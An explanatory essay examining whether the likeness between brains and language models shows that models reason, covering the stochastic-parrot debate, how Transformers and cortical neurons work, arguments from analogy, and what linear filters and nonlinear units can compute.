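# The "brains are just filters" argument: does likeness to the brain show that machines reason?

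## The dispute and the two systems it compares

The "brains are just filters" argument answers a common criticism of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Critics say that a language model does not reason because it only continues text in a statistically likely way. Defenders reply that a human brain does nothing more sophisticated, since it takes in a stream of sensation, keeps the regularities and drops the rest, and people still call the result reasoning. "Filter" here loosely means anything that extracts patterns from its input; engineers use the word more strictly. The argument is unrelated to the older "filter theory" of William James, Henri Bergson and Aldous Huxley, which holds that the brain lets through a consciousness that exists independently of it.

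Some defenders use the reply only to rebut the critic, while others go as far as claiming that models reason because they work as brains do. Both sides also rely on an often vague picture of what brains and models are.

### The parrot and the reply

The critic's side has had the slogan "stochastic parrot" since March 2021, when Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used it for language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until shortly before the paper was published.

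Much of the paper is about other problems, such as biased training text and misdirected research effort. Bender and her co-authors used the parrot to explain why readers find sense in machine text. People understand one another by working out what the other person believes and intends, even when reading a stranger's writing, and they read a model's output the same way. But the model learned only from the form of language, the co-authors argued, so its words express no beliefs or intentions for a reader to work out. They also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from language-understanding tests, which showed how much the models of the day had relied on those cues.

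A quarrel at Google helped make the phrase famous. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile of Bender, reports that Google approved the paper and then told its employees to take their names off it. Gebru and another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs, which both regard as retaliation.

The original criticism was about meaning, which is a separate matter from reasoning, but Bender has extended it to reasoning as well. In WHYY's public-radio piece *Artificial voices sound like us*, she holds that the systems do not reason or create and only put information together by probability. Most people now encounter the criticism in this form.

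Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted the best-known reply on December 4, 2022, four days after his company released ChatGPT: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that people make this move "ridiculously frequently", and that those who want to believe the models are intelligent are willing to take themselves as the point of reference and "devalue that to match what the language model can do". The retort has lasted long enough that Bender (2026) included in a slide deck the question of how she knows that her questioner is not a stochastic parrot.

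Altman offered no argument, but others have. Krellenstein gives an everyday version in *Stochastic parrots*, a short blog post, which suggests that human understanding may itself be mostly "a sophisticated stochastic process" and that brains do not seem to function very differently from the artificial networks they inspired. The blogger Scott Alexander made a much fuller case in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Alexander argues that the critic confuses a training process with its product. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, yet someone working out a sum is not thinking about reproduction. One level below evolution, Alexander holds, the brain learns largely by predicting the next piece of sensory data, much as a model learns by predicting the next piece of text. It does not follow that either the brain or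 the model spends its time thinking about predictions.

### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Transformers*, a set of course slides, Wollowski (2024) uses the words "Thanks for all the" as an example. The model's output includes P(fish | Thanks for all the), the probability that "fish" comes next, along with the probability of every other token. A program then picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, which is the stochastic part of the process. The program adds the token to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds.

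Older systems predicted the next word by counting. An n-gram model, as Bender and colleagues explain, predicts each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer. Counting is impractical for much longer sequences because any collection of text contains only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, so nearly every row in a table of their counts would be blank. A neural network instead calculates a prediction for any sequence, including ones that never occurred in the training text.

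The Transformer is the kind of network now in general use. The small ones in *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), a paper on training methods, are convenient examples. The smallest turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers, and passes the vectors through six layers. Every layer begins with a step called attention, which moves information between positions in the text. The network computes three more lists of numbers from each vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into shares that sum to one, averages the values using the shares as weights, and adds the result to the current vector. Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". If "keys" gets a large share, the network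 can favour "are" over "is" as the next token, even though "cabinet" is closer.

The layer then processes each position separately. It computes many weighted sums of the numbers in the vector and passes each sum through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. It then combines the results in another round of weighted sums. Engineers call the units that do this "neurons". In the *ExpertMuon-Compass* models, each layer has several copies of this machinery, called experts, and a small routing step selects two of them for each token. After the last layer, one more set of weighted sums produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into the probabilities.

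The multipliers in all these sums are the network's weights, or parameters. The smallest model in the paper has 329,781,248 of them. About 103 million only translate tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, about 25 million belong to attention, and nearly all the rest are in the experts. Models that people talk to are larger. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards. That model uses 2.8 billion of its parameters to process any one token.

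These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. In the long opening stage, pre-training, the network receives real text and assigns probabilities to each possible next token. The training program penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token was "fish" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. At 0.9 it would be about 0.1. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, which way a small change would reduce the penalty. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in that direction and repeats the process with more text. Wollowski (2025) notes in *Large Language Models* that one standard collection of web pages, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, holds 156 billion tokens of English after filtering to remove duplicates, computer code and sentences with words on a blocklist.

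This procedure determines what the network is penalised for but not how it arrives at its answer, which researchers have to find out afterwards by examining the numbers inside it. Alexander's essay describes a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This requires some record of how many characters the line already has. The researchers found that the model represents the count as a position along a helix-like curve in six-dimensional space, and compares it with the allowed line length by what amounts to rotating such curves. Training on next tokens produced this method without any engineer designing it.

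Pre-training alone produces a system that continues documents. Developers train it further to make it answer questions. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* lists a typical sequence, which starts with pre-training and two stages that extend it. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference optimisation, developers then take pairs of answers in which one is better and adjust the weights to make the better one more probable relative to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning. In its common form, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a checking program or another model scores them, and the update makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model is trained to get a good score and need not match any existing text.

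Developers use reinforcement learning mainly to produce what they call reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, the chain of thought, before giving an answer. Such a model still generates one token at a time from a probability distribution, but the probabilities no longer come only from learning to predict the next word of internet text. In 2021, Bender and her co-authors illustrated seemingly coherent machine text with output from GPT-3, a model that came before this kind of training was usual.

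In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed. It retains earlier parts of a conversation because their text, along with the numbers already computed from it, remains available as input. While the model computes a single token, information moves through the layers in one direction. It returns to the first layer only after the model has written the token, which becomes part of the next input.

### How a cortical network works

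The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, two to four millimetres thick, and human thought and language depend heavily on it. It contains about 16 billion of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Anatomists divide most of it into six layers. The example Transformer above also has six layers, but this is a coincidence, and the word "layer" means something different in each case. Cortical layers are sheets of tissue, and signals do not pass through them in a fixed order from bottom to top.

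A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is about 70 thousandths of a volt more negative than the outside. Signals from other cells push the voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down a long fibre called the axon. A stronger input produces more spikes or earlier ones but hardly changes their size, so a neuron conveys information through how often and exactly when it fires.

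The far end of the axon connects to other neurons at junctions called synapses. An arriving spike can cause a synapse to release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a tiny gap and changes the voltage of the next cell. Many cortical synapses release nothing on a large share of spikes. Most cortical neurons use the transmitter glutamate, which raises the receiving cell's voltage, while a minority use GABA, which generally holds it down. A typical cortical neuron has thousands of synapses on its branches, and a signal's effect depends partly on where it arrives and which other signals arrive nearby at the same time. A single branch can respond much more strongly to several inputs together than to the same inputs spread out. A weighted sum followed by a threshold is therefore a simplification of even one cell.

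Cortical wiring is full of loops. The primary visual area is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, but the fibres that bring those signals account for only a small minority of its synapses. Most of the others come from neurons nearby or elsewhere in the cortex, including areas further along the visual pathway that send connections back. Activity goes round these loops continuously, even after the input stops.

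Chemicals called neuromodulators add a slower kind of control. Small groups of cells deep in the brain release dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine over wide regions, altering how readily populations of neurons fire and how easily their synapses change. The same circuit can respond differently to the same input depending on whether the person is alert, drowsy or expecting a reward.

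Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and most neuroscientists take this to be the main physical basis of learning. These changes happen throughout life while the brain is working, with no separate training phase after which the connections become fixed. Researchers know a good deal about how single synapses change, but they do not yet know what rule coordinates the changes across a whole brain.

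### Why the two share a vocabulary

Engineers took the words "neuron" and "neural network" from biology, and the first artificial neurons were part of a theory of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each nerve cell as a logical device that is either on or off, and showed that networks of these cells could carry out calculations with true and false statements. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio says that they were in a sense describing the first artificial neural network. By the mid-1950s artificial neurons were on the research programme of the Dartmouth summer project. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the project's funding proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence". In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron,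 which learned by changing the strength of its connections after a wrong answer. He too presented it as a model of the brain. In the 1980s the connectionist movement, led by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton among others, trained networks of several layers by backpropagation and offered them as models of human memory and language. Today's language models descend from that work. They use the same weighted sums and adjustable connections, but have no equivalent of the brain's spikes and chemistry. Their attention mechanism has a psychological name, but it was first developed to improve machine translation.

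Connectionism also had critics. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the networks could not in principle learn language because their internal states lacked the necessary structure. They thought the dispute was already old, and confessed to "a gnawing sense of deja vu". In *LLMs and Human Cognition*, Strohmaier connects their argument to Noam Chomsky's recent dismissal of language models. Chomsky's objection seems to be the reverse of theirs, that the models learn too much. He argues that because the models do as well with "impossible" languages that no human could acquire, they reveal nothing about human languages. Strohmaier thinks both objections rest on the conviction that human learning consists of framing and testing hypotheses, and that adjusting parameters to fit statistics is a different activity.

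## The argument, premise by premise

The criticism behind the parrot slogan, as people now apply it to reasoning, has two premises. The first is that language models extract patterns from text, and the second is that whatever extracts patterns does not reason. The conclusion is that language models do not reason. Someone who replies that brains are filters too could be disputing the second premise, denying that brains and models differ in kind, or arguing that models reason. People easily switch between these replies, even though each needs a very different amount of evidence.

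### Three versions

The defensive version goes like this:

1. Brains extract patterns.
2. Brains reason.
3. So extracting patterns does not rule out reasoning.

This inference is valid. The critic's middle step is that if something extracts patterns, it does not reason. The brain is a counterexample because it does both. This shows only that extracting patterns does not rule out reasoning. It does not show that machines reason. Similarly, dogs have four legs and bark, so having four legs does not rule out barking, but that does not make tables any more likely to bark.

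Critics usually say that a model *only* matches patterns, and the word "only" changes the argument. If they mean that a model does nothing beyond pattern matching, then for the brain to be a counterexample, it must also do nothing beyond pattern matching, which is a large and disputed claim. The critic also has to say what lies beyond pattern matching and show that models lack it. If "only" means "without reasoning", the critic has assumed the conclusion.

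The sameness version claims more:

1. Brains extract patterns.
2. Language models extract patterns.
3. So brains and language models do not differ in kind.

Sharing a feature does not by itself make two things the same in kind. Bats and bees both fly, but they differ in kind for most purposes. The purpose here is to sort things by whether they reason, so the shared feature has to settle that question.

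The positive version is the most ambitious:

1. Language models work as brains do.
2. Brains reason.
3. So language models reason.

If "work as brains do" means working like brains in every respect, the conclusion follows, but the first premise is false because cortical activity runs in continuous loops and synapses change throughout life, while a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. If the phrase means working like brains in some respects, the conclusion follows only if those respects are the ones that make brains reason.

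Both the sameness version and the positive version therefore also need the premise that the feature brains share with models is what makes brains reason. The feature must also be enough for reasoning. A supply of oxygen, for example, helps brains reason, but not everything with a supply of oxygen can reason.

### Spam filters, immune systems and retinas

A simple spam filter helps test whether extracting patterns is enough for reasoning. It learns from examples how often each word occurs in junk mail and in honest mail. Suppose "lottery" appears in 4% of junk messages and 0.1% of honest ones, while "winner" appears in 3% and 0.3%. Then "lottery" multiplies the odds that a message is junk by 40, and "winner" multiplies them by 10. If half of all mail is junk, and we assume for simplicity that the words occur independently, the odds that a message with both words is junk are 400 to 1. The filter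 can apply the pattern it has extracted to messages that nobody has sent before.

The immune system does something comparable with molecules. Each B cell, a type of white blood cell, carries its own receptor, which the body assembles largely at random. Cells whose receptors stick to an invader multiply, their copies mutate, and the copies that stick best survive. Some descendants remain for decades, ready to respond to the same invader or a similar one.

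In the retina, around a hundred million light-sensitive cells feed about a million nerve fibres. Many of the cells that send those fibres compare the light in a small spot with the light in the ring around it, so they respond strongly to edges and weakly to evenly lit areas. The retina is an especially awkward case for the defender because it is brain tissue that grows out of the embryonic brain.

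None of these systems reasons in the sense that interests either side. Engineers do call the spam filter's calculation "inference", and someone could insist that it is a kind of reasoning. That would save the extra premise, but the conclusion would then be only that language models reason in the sense that spam filters do, which critics need not dispute.

A better response is that brains extract patterns of a richer kind. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point to a tradition of empiricist philosophy, going back to David Hume, which holds that flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of rational decision-making. If that is right, some kinds of pattern extraction may be enough for reasoning. But because retinas are filters too, knowing that brains are filters doesn't help show whether a particular model extracts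 patterns of that kind, and someone would have to examine the model to find out.

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) report a similar complaint from colleagues. One can say that both an artificial network and a brain perform a nonlinear transformation of their input, meaning roughly that the output is not just a scaled sum of the inputs. Because this statement covers everything a brain does, it doesn't explain what the brain computes or how.

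### When a likeness is evidence

An invalid argument can still give some support to its conclusion. The sameness and positive versions are arguments from analogy, and Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) sets out their usual form. If two things are alike in certain known respects and one has a further feature, the other plausibly has it too. Thomas Reid used this form in 1785 to argue that other planets might be inhabited, since they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as Earth does, and several have moons. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine, which has a similar chemical structure. Schaumann guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain, and it did.

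Reid's list of likenesses was at least as long as Schaumann's. But a drug's structure strongly influences its effects, while having a moon has no obvious connection with supporting life. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, introduced terms for this difference in 1966. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between two things, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations hold within one of the two, as between Earth's having a moon and its supporting life. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, with none of the causes among the known differences. Bartha's own theory similarly requires a clear link, in the familiar case, between the known likenesses and the inferred one, and no reason to think that the link fails in the new case.

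John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general template can sort good analogies from bad. Bartha explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020) that, for Norton, each good analogy is justified by some particular fact about its subject. Guest and Martin use Norton's example of melting points. We can infer the melting point of a chemical element from one sample because elements are uniform, but we can't do the same for wax because "wax" covers many mixtures.

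Brains and language models have horizontal likenesses. Both combine many inputs, change their connections in response to examples, and pick up regularities. Their differences include the brain's spikes, loops, neuromodulators and lifelong learning. The vertical relation is missing, because neuroscience has no agreed account of what in a brain produces reasoning. Without one, nobody can say with confidence whether the crucial part is among the likenesses or the differences. Learning surely has more to do with reasoning than moons have to do with life, so the analogy is better than Reid's. It gives us good reason to investigate whether models reason, but not enough to conclude that they do.

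### Why matching data is not enough

Researchers sometimes try to close the gap with measurements. They show that a network makes human-like choices, or that its internal activity predicts recordings from human brains, and conclude that it works as people do. Guest and Martin object that this reasoning reverses a sound conditional, a mistake called affirming the consequent. If a model works as the brain does, its data should match human data. But matching data don't prove that the model works as the brain does, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained.

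Their illustration is a pair of clocks that look identical and keep the same time, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. We learn nothing about the cogs by studying the microchip. It would be a bad analogy to argue that because clockwork clocks show the time and need winding, digital clocks, which also show the time, need winding too. Very different mechanisms can do the same job, a principle philosophers call multiple realizability.

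The warning applies to language. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, a paper on simulated brain experiments, gives the example of a researcher who finds that the features of a model trained to predict the next word also predict brain activity, and wrongly concludes that the brain must be predicting words too. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, applies Guest and Martin's reasoning to claims that neural networks reveal how people handle language.

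Still, a match can be evidence without being proof. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation, which scientists use all the time, has the same logical form. A match is stronger evidence the less likely it would be otherwise. Write W for "the model works as the brain does" and M for the match. Observing M multiplies the odds of W by P(M | W) / P(M | not W). If a match is 90% likely when W is true and 80% likely when it is false, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.125. Language models learn from human writing, so human-sounding output is likely whether or not W is true and barely changes the odds. A match in some quirk that the training text does not display would be stronger evidence.

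Guest and Martin also notice that researchers apply the test unevenly. Changes too slight for people to see can make a network classify an image of an obvious panda as a gibbon. Researchers usually say that the network needs adjusting, and rarely conclude that it was never like a visual system. If they count matches as evidence of likeness, they also have to count mismatches like this one as evidence against it.

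### Levels and redescription

The strongest published defences mostly keep to the defensive version. Millière and Buckner named the critic's error the redescription fallacy: concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because its operations can also be described in simpler, lower-level terms. Hammers striking strings in a piano still produce harmony, and neurons firing in a brain still produce thought. The critic can repair the argument by adding evidence that a system that fits the lower-level description could not have the ability.

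In their later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a narrower form of the fallacy. A critic notes that pre-training rewards a model for predicting tokens, infers that predicting tokens is all it does, and concludes that it cannot reason. This argument leaves out the later stages of training, which have other goals. It also treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

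Some critics make neither mistake. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are Blockheads, because the models write text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But they take seriously the sceptical view that models interpolate, succeeding on problems close enough to their training examples and failing unpredictably further away. Experiments can test this claim about what models do, but pointing out that brains are filters does not answer it.

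Alexander's complaint that critics confuse a training process with its product rests on a scheme of four levels.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimisation | Evolution favours survival and reproduction | Companies look for profit |
| Learning | The brain adjusts itself to predict sensation | Training adjusts weights to predict text |
| What learning produces | Knowledge about tigers, steps for doing sums | "Probably" a model of the world |
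| Low-level machinery | Doughnut-shaped patterns in cells that track location | Helix-like curves that track line length |

Alexander is right that a description of the second level does not settle what is on the third. But in his Astral Codex Ten essay he goes further, concluding that nothing at any level supports the idea that humans really think while AIs only predict. That conclusion depends on what learning has produced inside models, about which Alexander offers only a conjecture. The line-break study gives the conjecture some support, but keeping count of characters is far simpler than working out a proof. He also grants that the two kinds of prediction are not exactly alike and that some differences in the algorithms may matter.

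Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use a similar comparison with evolution. They attack what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "Justaism", the habit of dismissing a model as "just" something. They write that people are, by the same logic, "just next-child producers". They admit that the comparison is loose, because our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than internet text, and competition for resources may have pushed evolution towards thought in a way that predicting text does not. Their main demand is that a critic who reduces a model to its training objective explain why the same reduction does not apply to people.

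A critic can fairly answer that demand by pointing out that we have plenty of evidence that people reason, and nobody's confidence in that rests on a theory of how brains learn. A simple learning objective therefore doesn't cast doubt on human reasoning, whereas the two sides dispute the evidence that models reason. A critic can consistently treat a model's training as grounds for suspicion, but the comparison with people rules out treating it as proof that the model doesn't reason. Hussain and colleagues ask for no more than this, and say that they offer no positive argument that models think.

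### Explaining an ability away

Critics can also skip the general principle and attack the evidence from behaviour. Four philosophers, two of them at Google, examine two ways of doing this in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025).

What the philosophers call the robustness strategy assumes that a real ability should show up across all the tasks that call for it. If a model solves a puzzle but fails when someone changes the names, the ability is no longer the best explanation of the original success, and we should be less confident that the model has it. The philosophers accept this in principle but think that critics apply it too quickly, because a failure may have a cause other than a missing ability. For example, models that miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" received the word as a few tokens and had no direct view of its letters, so the error is more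 like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

People fail in similar ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a related mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but some models gave that answer even when the riddle was rewritten so that the mother died instead. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that both errors come from matching a question too quickly to a familiar answer. A single failure therefore doesn't settle whether a model can reason. Repeated failures whenever a problem departed from its usual wording would be stronger evidence that it can't.

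The etiological strategy appeals to a system's causal history, most commonly by arguing that training on next-token prediction already explains a model's answers, so reasoning is superfluous. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better. Often they do not compete. For example, predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small logic problem, and a model might learn to solve it by learning some logic. Similarly, neurons explain human behaviour without making human thoughts superfluous. A critic who insists that the explanations compete must either debunk human reasoning as well or say what is different about the machine.

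The explanation from training is not clearly better either. A model's having been trained to predict the next token is equally compatible with a right answer and a wrong one, so we can't use that fact to predict which it will give. We can derive predictions from the hypothesis that the model relies on superficial pattern matching, such as that small changes in wording will cause errors. But that is a separate hypothesis, and it could be false even of a model trained to predict the next token.

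In another form of the strategy, the critic argues that a machine with the wrong kind of history cannot have the ability at all. Bender and her co-authors argued this way about meaning, saying that training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The critic then has to show that the missing history is necessary and that nothing in training supplies it. Grzankowski and colleagues think both claims are usually contestable.

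They allow that the two explanations sometimes compete. Training text is full of people's reports of conscious feeling, and learning from these plausibly explains a model's own reports completely, without supposing that the model has feelings. The parallel for reasoning would be a problem whose solution was also in the training text for the model to imitate. Their own position, "modest inflationism", allows people to credit models with beliefs and knowledge in a thin sense, but it treats rational deliberation as one of the more demanding states that call for caution, and so falls well short of the claim that models reason as people do.

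### Cognitive cousins

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, defends a view much closer to the positive version. In an August 2026 episode of Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he described language models as our "cognitive cousins". Sripada agrees that counting similar outputs will settle little, and looks for shared mechanisms of the kind that cognitive scientists think human thought depends on.

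One candidate is the division between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Sripada compares the fast kind to recalling facts stored in a model's weights, such as which sport Michael Jordan played. He suggests that the slow kind resembles what a model does when it works out a new rule from its prompt or writes a chain of thought. His laboratory tested the comparison on Gemma 2B, a small Google model that had learned only to predict text. The researchers told the model that a crayon was red and had it complete a sentence about the crayon's colour, which it would ordinarily do with "red". They then added a rule that swapped red and blue, and found separate pathways in the network for the habit and the rule. Making the rule long and burdensome hurt performance specifically where habit and rule disagreed, as mental load does in people.

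His other main candidate is the production system, a theory of the mind associated with Allen Newell and John Anderson, in which many if-then rules act on a central store of information. A tea-making robot built this way might have the rules "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it". Sripada reads a Transformer's attention step as a graded rule: to the extent that a key matches a query, add the value. The vector that passes from layer to layer serves as the store. He explains why such different systems would converge by drawing on an idea from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins, that harder problems have fewer workable solutions, so systems that solve them tend to be alike.

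This is the right sort of argument because it proposes the vertical relation that the slogan lacks. The likeness to production systems is its weaker part. As Sripada mentions, production systems can express any computation, so a spam filter could be written as one and still not reason. Engineers also built the shared store into the Transformer, so it did not emerge from training.

The crayon experiment is better evidence, since researchers looked inside the model and interfered with it. But Sripada says that cognitive science has no detailed theory of how slow thinking works in people, and hopes that language models will supply one. Until there is such a theory, researchers can show that models and people respond alike to the same manipulations, a test that Guest and Martin's clocks would also pass, but they cannot confirm that the mechanisms are the same.

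Sripada acknowledges limits to his case. He estimates that a child is exposed to perhaps 100 million tokens of language, while a model needs 100 to 300 billion, and he calls the gap an embarrassment for his view. He also says that he leaned to one side for the sake of the discussion and had not settled the matter. When Carroll asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 500 feet away, Sripada admitted that he had been about to say "walk", the same wrong answer that models have given.

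Critics who argue from the differences also need an extra premise: they must show that reasoning depends on what machines lack. Only then would fixed weights or a lack of spikes count against machine reasoning. Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's way of solving a problem as not genuinely competent because it differs from ours. Different methods can both work, as when long multiplication and a table of logarithms give the right product.

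## What a filter is and what a network of filters can compute

In engineering, a filter is an operation that passes some features of a signal and suppresses others, as the bass control on an amplifier does. The best understood kind, the linear filter, replaces each number in a signal with a weighted sum of the numbers around it, using the same weights everywhere. This definition is exact enough that we can check whether brains and language models fit it.

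### An edge detector

A linear filter slides a short list of weights, called the kernel, along a signal one place at a time. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the kernel by their weights and adds the results. For example, the signal 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 could be the brightness along a strip that goes from dark to light. With the kernel (−1, 1), the first output is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0. At the third position, the kernel covers the last 0 and the first 1, so the output is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1. The whole output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which is nonzero only at the edge between dark and light. The kernel (½, ½) would instead give 0, 0, ½, 1, 1, which blurs the edge.

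Some cells in the visual cortex behave much like this. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots and bars of light onto a screen. Each neuron responded only to light in a small part of the visual field, its receptive field. In the neurons they named simple cells, the receptive field had parallel strips, and light raised the firing rate in one strip and lowered it in the next. An edge at the right place and angle made the cell fire strongly, while uniform light over the whole field barely changed its firing because the two effects cancelled. This pattern is the (−1, 1) kernel in two dimensions, and a weighted sum of the light in the receptive field predicts much of what a simple cell does.

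A convolutional network, a type used to recognise images, literally uses filters. It slides many small grids of weights, called kernels or filters, across a picture, and training sets those weights. Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, reproduces images that show what the units in one such network respond to. Units in early layers respond to edges, those in middle layers to textures and patterns, and those in late layers to objects and parts of objects.

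So "filter" is a fair technical term for an early stage of vision in both the cat and the machine, but it stops being accurate soon after that stage. Hubel and Wiesel also found complex cells, which respond to a bar at the right angle almost anywhere in the receptive field, and many of them respond to a dark bar as well as a light one. A linear filter can't respond to both, because if a light bar on a grey background raises its weighted sum, a dark bar in the same place must lower it.

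### Why stacked filters are not enough

Two linear filters applied in sequence are equivalent to a single linear filter, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum. For example, applying (−1, 1) to the output above, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, gives 0, 1, −1, 0. A single filter with the kernel (1, −2, 1) gives the same output from the original signal. As Antikythera points out, a network without some nonlinear step would therefore gain almost nothing from having more than one layer.

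Adding a yes-or-no decision at the end lets a filter compute a little more. A threshold unit, like the one in Rosenblatt's perceptron, outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if not. The spam filter that multiplied the odds for "lottery" and "winner" is a threshold unit, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each word adds a fixed amount to the total.

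No single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both". It is the rule for a light with a switch at each end of the stairs. Call the inputs x and y, their weights a and b, and the threshold t. The unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

- x = 0, y = 0, output 0: 0 ≤ t
- x = 1, y = 0, output 1: a > t
- x = 0, y = 1, output 1: b > t
- x = 1, y = 1, output 0: a + b ≤ t

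Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. A weighted sum fails here because each input always pushes the total in the same direction, whereas in exclusive-or the value of y reverses the effect of x. For the same reason, the spam filter could never learn that "lottery" and "winner" are each suspicious alone but harmless together. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this sort famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

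Two slightly different units can do it. A rectified unit computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero. Write r(z) for the larger of z and 0. Then

r(x + y) − 2r(x + y − 1)

is exclusive-or. If both inputs are 0, it gives 0 − 0 = 0. If exactly one is 1, it gives 1 − 0 = 1. If both are 1, it gives 2 − 2 = 0. The second unit stays silent until both inputs are on and then cancels the first.

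This small change makes depth worthwhile. With enough rectified units, a network can approximate almost any function of its inputs. The "neurons" in a Transformer layer are rectified units or smoother versions of them. They loosely resemble biological neurons, whose firing rates can't go below zero either. In 2020 Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues reported that branches of some human cortical neurons respond strongly to a moderate input and more weakly to a larger one. In their simulations, this let one branch compute exclusive-or, so a single cell may be able to do something a single threshold unit can't.

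### Attention, loops and memory

A filter applies the same kernel to every signal, whereas an attention network calculates its weights from the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of what these networks can compute, gives the rule for turning the matches between queries and keys into weights. The network divides each product of query and key by the square root of the number of entries in the key to get a score. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all positions. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Another sentence could reverse the scores, which would also reverse the weights.

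Suppose the text is "Ana took the red cup and Ben took the blue one. Ben's cup is". A fixed kernel could only give the most weight to the word a set distance back, so it would fail if someone swapped the two halves of the first sentence. Attention can record at "blue" that the colour goes with Ben, and a later layer can match "Ben's cup" to that record wherever "blue" appears.

The output of the simple filters above depends only on the inputs currently under the kernel. In a loop, a circuit's output returns as one of its inputs, so earlier inputs can also affect what it does next. If the two rectified units are connected this way, start at 0 and receive 1, 0, 1, 1, they output 1, 1, 0, 1. The output flips at every 1, so it records whether the count of 1s so far is odd. The same two units can do this for a sequence of any length, but they need the nonlinear step as well as the loop. Engineers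 also build linear filters with feedback, such as an echo that adds half of the previous output to each new input, but the output is still a weighted sum of all the inputs so far.

A circuit with loops, nonlinear units and a fixed number of possible states is a finite-state machine. With unlimited memory that it can read and write, it becomes a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a general-purpose computer, which keeps its symbols on an endless tape. The cortex has many loops, but a language model has none while it computes a single token, and researchers have worked out fairly exactly how this limits what it can compute.

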